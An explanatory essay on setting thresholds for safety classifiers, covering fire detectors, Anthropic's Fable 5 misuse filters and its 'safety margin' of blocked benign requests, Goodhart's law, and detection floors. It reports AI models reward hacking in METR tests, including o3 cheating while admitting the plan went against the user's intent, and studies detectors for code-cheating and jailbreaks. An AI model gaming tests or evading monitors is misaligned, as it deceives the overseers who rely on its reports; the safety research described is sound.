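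Penalties have worked better where detection was nearly complete. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can cheat only by tampering with files, so a program that compares the files before and after can catch it. Penalties based on this check kept cheating below 20% and preserved the model's performance on the real task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with strong penalties from detectors that read its activations as it wrote code. Cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the detectors remained accurate as the model changed.

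Part of that success may come from Jiang and colleagues' decision to label every attempt to cheat as positive, including attempts that failed. When they trained detectors only on successful cheating, the detectors ranked successes well on problems with editable tests, but many did worse than chance at ranking attempts in general. Such a detector could have a high measured detection rate for successful cheating and still leave failed attempts unpenalized.

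## What happens when catching harm comes first and false positives are allowed to rise?

If developers cap the miss rate but not the false positive rate, a filter that flags everything passes, and even a good classifier can end up flagging many benign items. In the normal model, a classifier with *d* = 3 has to flag 9% of benign items to miss only 5% of harmful ones, and 25% to miss only 1%. With *d* = 1, those figures rise to 74% and 91%.

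### Fire alarms set by their miss rate

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, set thresholds this way for two publicly available detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, that look for fire and smoke in camera images. The detectors draw boxes around anything suspicious and give each box a confidence between 0 and 1. An alarm needs one score for the whole image, so he compared three rules for getting one:

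- Highest box: the highest confidence of any box.
- Combined boxes: the three most confident boxes together, so that weak evidence adds up. Three boxes at 0.3 give a score of 0.66.
- Large boxes only: the highest confidence among boxes that cover at least 0.1% of the image, on the idea that smaller ones are often noise.

His procedure reverses the usual one. He takes *n* images that show fire or smoke and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate α, he calculates α(*n* + 1), rounds down to get *k*, and uses the *k*th lowest score as the threshold. Any image with at least that score sets off the alarm. With 999 images and a 5% target, *k* is 50. If a new fire image resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions among theirs. It therefore falls below the threshold with probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than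 α.

The procedure uses no benign images, and its guarantee would hold even if the scores were random. With too few fire images, the procedure produces the useless setting. If the target is 1% and there are fewer than 99 fire images, for example, *k* rounds down to zero and the alarm goes off for every image.

Sandireddy split 4,306 test images in half at random 200 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The average miss rate was at or just below the target for every combination of detector, rule and target. The false-positive rates were as follows.

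| Detector and rule | FPR at a 10% miss target | FPR at a 5% miss target | FPR at a 1% miss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, highest box | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n, combined boxes | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n, large boxes only | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s, highest box | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s, combined boxes | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s, large boxes only | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

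A camera taking one picture a minute would give 17 to 43 false alarms a day at the 5% target, and about 315 with the worst combination at the 1% target. An ordinary camera might give fewer, because many of the benign test images are easy to mistake for fire or smoke.

The large-boxes rule did so badly at the 1% target because some of the hardest images contain only a tiny, distant fire or a thin plume of smoke. The rule discards the small boxes around them, and an image with no boxes left scores zero. Missing only 1% of fire and smoke images required a threshold so close to zero that even a benign image with a very low score would set off the alarm. If 1% of the fire and smoke images had scored exactly zero, the threshold would have been zero, and every image would have set off the alarm.

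The other two rules have a milder version of the problem. For some images, the detector drew no box even at a confidence of 0.001. A few of these images have doubtful labels. One shows a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers, labeled as smoke. Under a strict miss target, how often everyone else gets a false alarm therefore depends on a handful of odd or mislabeled images.

A detector can also meet the target overall but fail to meet it for one kind of fire. At the 5% target with the highest-box rule, the detectors missed 8.2% and 8.6% of images that showed only smoke. They still met the target overall because they caught nearly all images that showed both smoke and flames. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the smoke-only images may matter most for early warning.

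### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made a similar choice for a chatbot when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the system notified the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 can't complete the high-risk requests. A false positive therefore gave the user a weaker answer, which is less bad than a refusal.

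Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the "safety margin", a set of requests that its classifiers block even though the company knows they are probably benign. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Someone might block requests that are almost certainly harmless because missing a harmful one would be much worse. Suppose it is *r* times as bad as flagging a benign one. Flagging a request that has a probability *p* of being harmful prevents an expected harm of *pr* and causes an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 10,000, the classifier should flag a request that is 99.98% likely to be harmless. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them makes a false positive less bad, which raises *r* and lowers the threshold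 further.

Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request. They should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which security professionals do every day but attackers do too. They let through many low-risk dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but block a large fraction of them as part of a safety margin. They aren't meant to block benign work, such as debugging, log analysis and studying for a certificate, but sometimes do.

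### The case for a wide margin, and the objections

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Useful and dangerous biology can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can use this ambiguity to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could help them significantly, with potentially catastrophic results. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who wanted it for other subjects.

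The margin also gives some protection when the classifiers fail. Anthropic expects most people who get past them to get only slightly past, reaching tasks inside the margin that are very unlikely to do harm.

Users quickly ran into false positives. The day after Fable's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, although it soon got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes the cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive and sometimes frustrating, but accepts that Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them.

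Lambert and others were much angrier about another safeguard. Anthropic had planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival language models. Critics objected that academic researchers couldn't test such a model properly and that nobody could trust it. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic gave in the next day and agreed to send these requests openly to Opus 4.8. Secrecy would also have hidden the safeguard's false positives, because users who were wrongly flagged wouldn't have known to complain.

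The wide margin annoyed people and also hindered legitimate work. In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, the field where Anthropic sees the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. In cybersecurity, blocking a search for vulnerabilities that other tools can find hardly hinders attackers, who can use those tools, but defenders who wanted to use Fable lose its help. Supporters of the margin can reply that it is meant to catch more dangerous requests that look similar. The strength of that reply depends on how many such requests the margin catches, and none of Anthropic's announcements about the margin gives a number.

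### Why "less than 5% of sessions" is not a false-positive rate

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This trigger rate differs from a false positive rate in several ways.

A session can contain many requests, so the false positive rate per request could be far below 5%. If each session had 20 requests, and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a flag, 4.9% of sessions would have at least one flag. The per-session rate therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier cascade flagged in production.

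The figure also includes correct flags, and it doesn't show who was interrupted. Suppose 4% of sessions were about biology, nearly all of them harmless, and the classifiers flagged every one and nothing else. They would trigger in only 4% of sessions, but the false positive rate for people asking about biology would be 100%. Almost all biology queries were blocked when Fable 5 launched, so its false positives were probably closer to this example than to an even spread across all users.

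The share can even fall without any change to the classifiers. Biologists who keep getting Opus 4.8 may stop asking Fable 5 about biology, which leaves fewer requests to flag.

### Changes over the summer

The first revision increased false positives. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check their nationalities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

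Later revisions went the other way. The table shows what Anthropic announced about each one.

| Date | Change | Effect on flags | Evidence on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Flags in less than 5% of sessions | Fable 5 made no progress on cyber test tasks, and complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests in a partner's test |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | More benign coding requests flagged, no figure given | Blocked the reported behavior in over 99% of cases |
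| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research |
| 1 September | New cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Flagged essentially all harmful examples in a test |

Anthropic gave figures for the July classifier's detection and the August classifier's fallbacks, but not for the July classifier's extra false positives or the August classifier's detection.

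### What an 85% drop can mean

The August figure covers biology fallbacks of all kinds in Anthropic's own testing. Suppose the old classifier had sent 1,000 requests to the weaker model, 950 of them benign and 50 harmful. After an 85% drop, 150 remain. These could be all 50 harmful requests and 100 benign ones, which would be excellent, or 8 harmful and 142 benign, in which case most of the harmful requests now get through.

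The normal model shows how each outcome could arise. A classifier with *d* = 2 and a detection rate of 95% has an FPR of 36%. Raising the threshold could cut the FPR by 85%, to 5.4%, but would lower the detection rate to 65%. Retraining the classifier to reach *d* = 3.25 could achieve the same cut while keeping the detection rate at 95%. Because the FPR falls equally in both cases, telling them apart requires testing the classifier on harmful examples.

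Anthropic attributes the improvement largely to a better classifier. It rewrote the rules that tell the classifier which content to block, described the benign uses in more detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. It also says the boundary between allowed and blocked content moved, so the margin now includes fewer benign requests. These changes could plausibly reduce false positives without many more misses, but "generally trigger" could mean a detection rate of 99% or 85%. By then, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, and they still included requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

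When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* instead described the same 85% as a drop in flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. That would be much closer to a fall in the false positive rate, though only for one kind of benign request.

Anthropic describes the cybersecurity figure both as 60% fewer false positives and as 60% fewer interventions, and says that part of the drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, including in response to some requests that Anthropic had meant to block in Fable 5. Allowing these requests reduces the number of flags even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

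Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides evidence on both kinds of error by comparing several models, each with its own safeguards, on harmful requests and on defensive work. To find the defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's safeguards did not catch all of the forbidden searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more because they usually lack the source code.

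Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of the harmful examples, so the fall in false positives came with no obvious loss of detection. But a test on which classifiers score nearly perfectly can't reveal a small loss on harder examples. Anthropic chose to keep a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

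## Is this the same failure as a model gaming its proxy objective?

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they care about. The number of flags, which Anthropic used to report its progress over the summer, is a proxy for how well a filter stops harmful requests and leaves everyone else alone. A proxy becomes a proxy objective when a person or program tries to push it up or down. Much of the writing on AI safety concerns models that score well on a proxy objective while failing at the real task. A useless filter with an excellent false-positive rate (FPR) closely resembles these models when a team tries to minimize the FPR. When a team only caps it, underspecification, another idea from machine learning, explains more.

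### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they describe four mechanisms for it. They imagine a regulator who can't observe the goal and so accepts only states of the world in which some metric reaches a cutoff. For a filter, the states are configurations, the metric is the share of benign items the filter leaves alone, and a cutoff of 99% is the same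 as a 1% cap on the FPR.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a classifier that all have a true FPR of 1%, and tests each on 1,000 benign items. The average version flags ten of them, but the one with the fewest flags will typically have about five. That version looks twice as good as the average, but its true FPR is the same. Noise like this makes the selected version disappointing but not useless. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this mechanism doesn't feel like what the original law was about, and for filters the objection seems fair.

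In the **extremal** case, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range of a metric fails at extreme values. In the normal model, suppose each version's threshold is halfway between the average benign score and the average harmful one. As *d* rises from 1 to 3, the FPR falls from 31% to 6.7% and the detection rate rises from 69% to 93%. Among these versions, a lower FPR always means better detection, so a team could reasonably treat the FPR as a measure of quality. But a failed version that flags nothing has the lowest FPR of all, 0%, and detects nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which typical outputs avoid the problem but optimizing too hard leads out of the typical range.

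In the **causal** form, the regulator changes the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. The good versions above had low FPRs because their scores separated harmful items from benign ones. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR without improving that separation. Manheim and Garrabrant's closest example is a teacher who changes students' grades. The fit isn't exact, because changed grades are false and don't change what the students learned, whereas a higher threshold actually reduces false alarms and lets more attacks through.

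The failure can also be **adversarial**, meaning that someone with other goals breaks the relationship between the metric and the real objective. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding them. Similarly, a vendor whose contract pays for an FPR below 1% could deliver a filter that flags nothing. Misuse filters also face attackers, but attackers who get past a filter lower its detection rate without changing its FPR, and they would try to do so whichever metric the team had used to set the threshold.

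Minimizing the FPR can produce at least the extremal and causal effects. Capping it in the usual way produces neither, because the team sets each candidate's threshold so that it flags 1% of benign items. Good and bad candidates then have the same FPR, so there is no relationship between FPR and quality among them that could collapse.

The damage from hard selection depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the case where the proxy is the goal plus noise, and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the states with the highest metric get worse as the metric rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly distinguishes benign, weak and strong regimes. Failed training runs could have this effect on a search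 for the lowest FPR because, even if they are rare among all versions, they collect at the end of the scale where the team is looking.

### What happens to an attribute that the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective covers only some of them. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but their objective includes only the first two. The four attributes compete for space on the page and users' attention, which the example represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100. If none can go below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement ends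 with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

Under their assumptions, if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little, spend what this frees on an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so it hadn't yet reached the best state. The assumptions are these:

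- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- All attributes draw on a limited supply of resources, and more of any one of them always uses up more.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The robot's objective rises with each attribute it includes and ignores the others.
- The robot keeps improving its score until it reaches the best one available, or increases it without limit.

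Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such an outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the omitted attribute might be worth sacrificing. In another theorem, they give the conditions under which the person's losses can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

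Suppose a team has to minimize its filter's compute while keeping the FPR at or below 1%. Neither requirement covers detection. The team uses the two-stage cascade from the normal model, with a poor detector first (*d* = 1) and a good one second (*d* = 3). The poor detector needs 1 unit of compute per item, the good one needs 10, and nearly all traffic is benign.

| Setting | Compute per request | FPR | Detection rate |
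|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector on everything | 10 | 1% | 75% |
| Cascade that forwards 50% | 6 | 1% | 70% |
| Cascade that forwards 10% | 2 | 1% | 37% |
| Poor detector alone | 1 | 1% | 9% |
| No filter | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Every row meets the cap and has a lower cost than the row above. A team that kept following its instructions would eventually switch the filter off, as the theorem predicts. The table also shows why a sensible team might start cutting costs this way. Saving the first 4 units lowers detection by 5 percentage points, which may well be a good trade, but saving the next 4 lowers it by 33 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this pattern in general, because trades that help at first tend to become harmful as the omitted attribute gets scarcer.

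The model fits less well in other respects. It assumes that detection uses up the resource the team is saving, but a classifier with reversed scores takes as much compute as one that works, so pressure to save compute can't explain why anyone would end up with it. Detection also can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited to roughly the harm that would occur with no filter, plus the harm from whatever people do because they trust the filter. Real teams usually stop well before the last row because someone remembers the filter's purpose, though a fall in detection from 70% to 37% is much easier to overlook.

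### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is the usual name for a model getting a high score in a way that its designers didn't intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

*J*(proxy, π) < *J*(proxy, π′) and *J*(true, π) > *J*(true, π′)

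where *J* is the average total reward. In other words, someone could switch from π to π′ and see the score improve while the real result got worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner if clean. If the robot gets rewards for only the attic and the bedroom, its reward and the owner's are an unhackable pair, because increasing the robot's score never lowers the owner's total. If it gets a reward for only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

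A score that rises as the FPR falls is hackable in this sense, because a filter that flags nothing outscores a better filter with an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 75%. With a cap, the result depends on which filters one compares. Suppose a filter scores 1 if it meets the cap and 0 otherwise. All filters that meet the cap then have the same score, and Skalse and colleagues count a constant reward as unhackable because nobody can raise it while lowering the true reward. A constant score can't lead a team to a worse filter, but it can't help them avoid one either. If the comparison also includes filters that exceed the cap, the score is hackable, because a filter that flags nothing outscores an excellent one with an FPR of 1.1%.

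Skalse and colleagues accept that their definitions are conservative. They prove that if policies can be random mixtures of other policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A team that already runs a decent filter and then minimizes the FPR could easily fit this definition. If the team caps the FPR instead, many filters tie for the best score, and whether the team ends up worse off depends on which one it picks.

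METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. On another set, where o3 could see the entire scoring function, attempts were more than 43 times as common, and it cheated in every run of one task. Confusion about what people wanted doesn't explain this, because when asked whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten.

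A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of its main measurements, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. It was 11.3 hours with the attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

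These cases differ from the useless filter in how they can be caught. The 270-hour figure is wrong because the model didn't solve the tasks it got credit for, and anyone who inspects the runs closely enough can discover this. A filter that flags nothing does have an FPR of zero, so its developers could measure that rate on ten million perfectly labeled benign items and still not discover that the filter is useless.

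The models in METR's tests also found the loopholes themselves, whereas no search is involved when a bug makes a classifier return 0.2 for every input. Something closer to gaming occurs when a detector's flags feed into a model's reward, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors, because training can then steer the model towards lies the detector misses.

Reward hacking also requires some earlier pressure towards a high score. METR notes that a model gets no reward during its tests, and takes the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in training. But a team can meet a false-positive cap with a useless filter on the first attempt, through bad luck and without any such pressure.

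One kind of reward hacking resembles the filter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several mechanisms called reward hacking, including exploiting test cases, tampering with the environment, and under-investing in aspects of quality that nobody measures. It warns against pooling them into a single rate. A cheap filter with poor detection is a case of under-investment, which requires no deceit and produces no false numbers.

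### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem behind the uneven training runs of Kramár and colleagues' probes. If a training procedure selects models only by their performance on held-out data, its choice among the many that perform equally well is arbitrary.

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was trained fifty times with only the random seed changed. The fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

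The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and *D* is how many days a patient stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so their early case counts look identical. But in this model, 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the ten-day disease, compared with less than 5% for the two-day disease. The paper shows that the forecast depends on an arbitrary choice, the value of *D* at which the fitting program starts.

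A filter with two thresholds and one false-positive target has the same structure, and the arbitrary choice among the pairs of thresholds that meet the target may depend on a default setting or on compute costs.

The cap on the FPR is a more severe case than the ones D'Amour and colleagues describe. All fifty of their networks recognize ordinary photographs, and the differences appear only in stress tests, which use unusual inputs. Kramár and colleagues' probes are closer to that pattern, because they performed similarly on short prompts and very differently on long ones. Filters that meet the cap can differ completely on the most ordinary attacks, and any collection of harmful examples would show the difference.

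D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the training data rewards the wrong solution. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer so well in the training images that the best possible model for those images had to use them. Retraining such a model reproduces the defect, whereas retraining an underspecified model gives varied results.

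The same contrast applies to filters under a cap. In the toxicology example, no threshold that meets the cap catches anything, so trying more settings doesn't help. When some of the settings that meet the cap catch 75% of attacks and others catch 9%, the cap alone doesn't determine which one to use.

### Is this only a forgotten requirement?

Someone might object that the useless filter needs no theory to explain it. The team wanted few false alarms and many catches, but specified only the first. Economists have long known that contracts leave things out, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list some of the reasons: honest mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce, and the effort of anticipating every case and drafting terms for it. On this view, the filter is useless because the specification was incomplete, and the team should complete it.

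For a plain cap on FPR, the objection is mostly right, because "underspecification" is hardly more than a name for a requirement with too many solutions. The comparison does suggest, though, that results will vary with choices nobody thought important, such as a random seed or a default setting. A good result from one configuration therefore may not carry over to another with the same FPR.

The plain description of minimizing covers the fact that a useless filter is allowed, but leaves out how likely a team is to end up with one and that the risk grows with the team's effort. Suppose 1 in 100 training runs fails and yields a classifier that never flags anything, while every working version has at least a few false positives. If the team picks the version with the lowest FPR, it picks a useless one whenever the batch contains one. If it instead picks at random among the versions that meet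 a cap, and half of the working versions meet it, it picks a useless one about 2% of the time.

| Versions trained | Chance of a useless filter, lowest FPR wins | Chance of a useless filter, random choice under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | 2% |

The specification is equally incomplete in every row, but more searching makes the outcome worse only for the team that minimizes. With ten versions, minimizing may be a sensible rule, since it picks a working filter nine times out of ten, and picks the best one if the thresholds are halfway between the two averages. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that an imperfect objective leads to disaster when the optimizer is capable enough but can still be useful when the optimizer's abilities are limited.

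Experiments on language models show a similar pattern. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), optimizing harder against a learned reward kept raising that reward, while the true reward rose and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this "true" reward was itself a model standing in for human judgment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* compares R1-Zero with its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning and an exploit rate of 0.6%, but treats the comparison as only suggestive because it comes from one model family.

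Optimizing a proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Pan and others in which optimizing hand-made proxy rewards did so in five of nine settings.

The omitted-attributes model also predicts where the bad settings will be. A team cutting compute costs under a cap should expect to lose detection where detection uses compute, such as in the share of traffic that a cascade forwards, but it has no reason to expect more reversed labels than before. The explanation that "the specification was incomplete" applies equally to both faults, so it doesn't help the team decide which to look for.

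*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the same selection pressure it will be used to apply. A team might check ten versions, find that the ones with fewer false positives also catch more attacks, and conclude that it can choose by false positive rate from then on. That check supports choosing among ten similar versions, but it provides very little evidence about the version with the lowest rate among five hundred.

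## How can a second constraint be added?

A useless filter can meet a false-positive target because the target doesn't measure detection. Developers can account for it by maximizing detection, setting a minimum for it, or penalizing misses. These methods differ most when the classifier is too weak to do its job. Some then yield no acceptable setting, while others still return a filter that never flags anything.

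### The Neyman–Pearson formulation

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the classic version in 1933:

maximize the detection rate, subject to FPR ≤ α

Never flagging still satisfies the cap, but it now loses to any filter that meets the cap and catches something.

To see which rule wins, suppose requests come in four recognizable kinds. (The figures are invented.)

| Kind | Share of benign requests | Share of harmful requests | Harmful share divided by benign share |
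|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 30% | 150 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 40% | 80 |
| 3 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 4 | 98.3% | 10% | 0.1 |

Flagging kind 1 adds detection at a rate of 150 percentage points per point of false positives, while flagging kind 3 adds 20. With false positives capped at 1%, the best plan starts by flagging all of kinds 1 and 2, which uses 0.7 points of the cap and catches 70% of harmful requests. The remaining 0.3 points aren't enough to flag all of kind 3, but flagging a random 30% of it reaches the cap and raises detection to 76%.

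The last column is the likelihood ratio, *L*(*x*) = *p*₊(*x*)/*p*₋(*x*), where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the densities of harmful and benign items. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) gives the general form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The best rule flags every item whose ratio is above some cutoff *k* and none whose ratio is below it. It flags items with a ratio of exactly *k* with whatever probability brings the FPR to α.

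The proof takes only a few lines. Let φ(*x*) be the probability that this rule flags item *x*, and ψ(*x*) the probability that some other rule within the cap does. Where *p*₊ is greater than *kp*₋, φ is 1 and can't be less than ψ. Where *p*₊ is smaller than *kp*₋, φ is 0 and can't be more than ψ. So the product (φ − ψ)(*p*₊ − *kp*₋) is never negative, and adding it up over all items gives

(TPR of φ − TPR of ψ) ≥ *k* × (FPR of φ − FPR of ψ)

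The right-hand side is at least zero, because φ uses the whole allowance and ψ can't use more. So φ catches at least as many harmful items as ψ.

Rigollet and Tong point out that nobody can compute this rule, because it requires the true distributions of both classes. Developers use a classifier's score in place of the ratio, and a threshold on the score is optimal only if the score ranks items in the same order as the ratio. The toxicology students' requests break this condition because they are harmless but score higher than every attack. Rigollet and Tong start from a collection of simple classifiers and search for the weighted vote that does best on labelled harmful examples while keeping errors on labelled benign examples under a slightly tightened cap.

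The two errors can also swap roles. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, cap errors in the rare class. For a misuse filter, this means capping the miss rate and then minimizing false positives. The useless setting is then to flag everything, which is chosen only if no other setting meets the cap.

### Training for a required rate

Developers usually pick the threshold after training, so they train the classifier to separate the classes in general, including at false-positive rates the company would never accept. A classifier that caught fewer positives at a 20% false-positive rate but more at 1% would suit the company better.

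In *Prodding the ROC Curve*, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues (2001) wanted to predict which customers of a telephone company would leave for a competitor. The company needed a classifier with a specified accuracy on one of the two groups, either customers who leave or customers who stay, so the researchers proposed four algorithms that take this requirement into account during training. Each gave a reliable improvement, which they describe as modest but valuable to the company.

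Neither training this way nor the Neyman–Pearson formulation ensures that the resulting classifier is good enough, though. If the best classifier within the cap catches 3% of attacks, both methods will return it.

### A floor on detection

A detection floor rules such a classifier out. The requirement becomes

FPR ≤ α and detection rate ≥ β

On the ROC plot, acceptable settings lie in a rectangle in the upper left corner. If the curve doesn't pass through the rectangle, no threshold is acceptable.

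In the normal model, one can calculate how good the score has to be. A cap of 1% puts the threshold at 2.326 or higher, and catching a share β of harmful items then requires a minimum separation *d*:

| Detection floor at an FPR of at most 1% | Smallest *d* that meets it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.33 |
| 80% | 3.17 |
| 90% | 3.61 |
| 95% | 3.97 |
| 99% | 4.65 |

The best classifier in the earlier examples, with *d* = 3, fails an 80% floor, so the correct answer is "no acceptable setting." The team can then improve the score, relax one of the limits openly, or decide not to rely on the filter. A program that searches for thresholds needs a way to report this outcome, because returning the last setting it tried or a default of 0.5 would hide the fact that the search failed.

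In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) report such a failure. Their detector looks for jailbreaks and planted instructions in text and images. It compares a language model's internal activations with those for about 65,000 stored examples and finds the most similar ones. Its score is the share of these that are malicious, averaged over several layers of the model. They used the Neyman–Pearson method, choosing the settings with the fewest misses on validation data among those with an FPR of at most 0.1%. In one experiment, they looked for a configuration that several models could share, but they left out SmolVLM2 because no candidate met the limit.

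If the only constraint is a cap on false positives, a detector can normally meet it by never flagging anything. But *SALLIE*'s thresholds only go up to 1, and it flags any item that scores at or above the threshold. A benign item whose nearest neighbors are all malicious in every layer scores 1, so the detector flags it at every allowed threshold. If the search had included a threshold of 1.01, SmolVLM2 would have met the cap with no false positives and no detections.

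When Azov and colleagues tuned all the settings for SmolVLM2 separately, they did find some that met the cap. The chosen setting missed 29% of attacks on the validation images. On the test images, it flagged no benign images but missed every jailbreak and 59% of the planted instructions.

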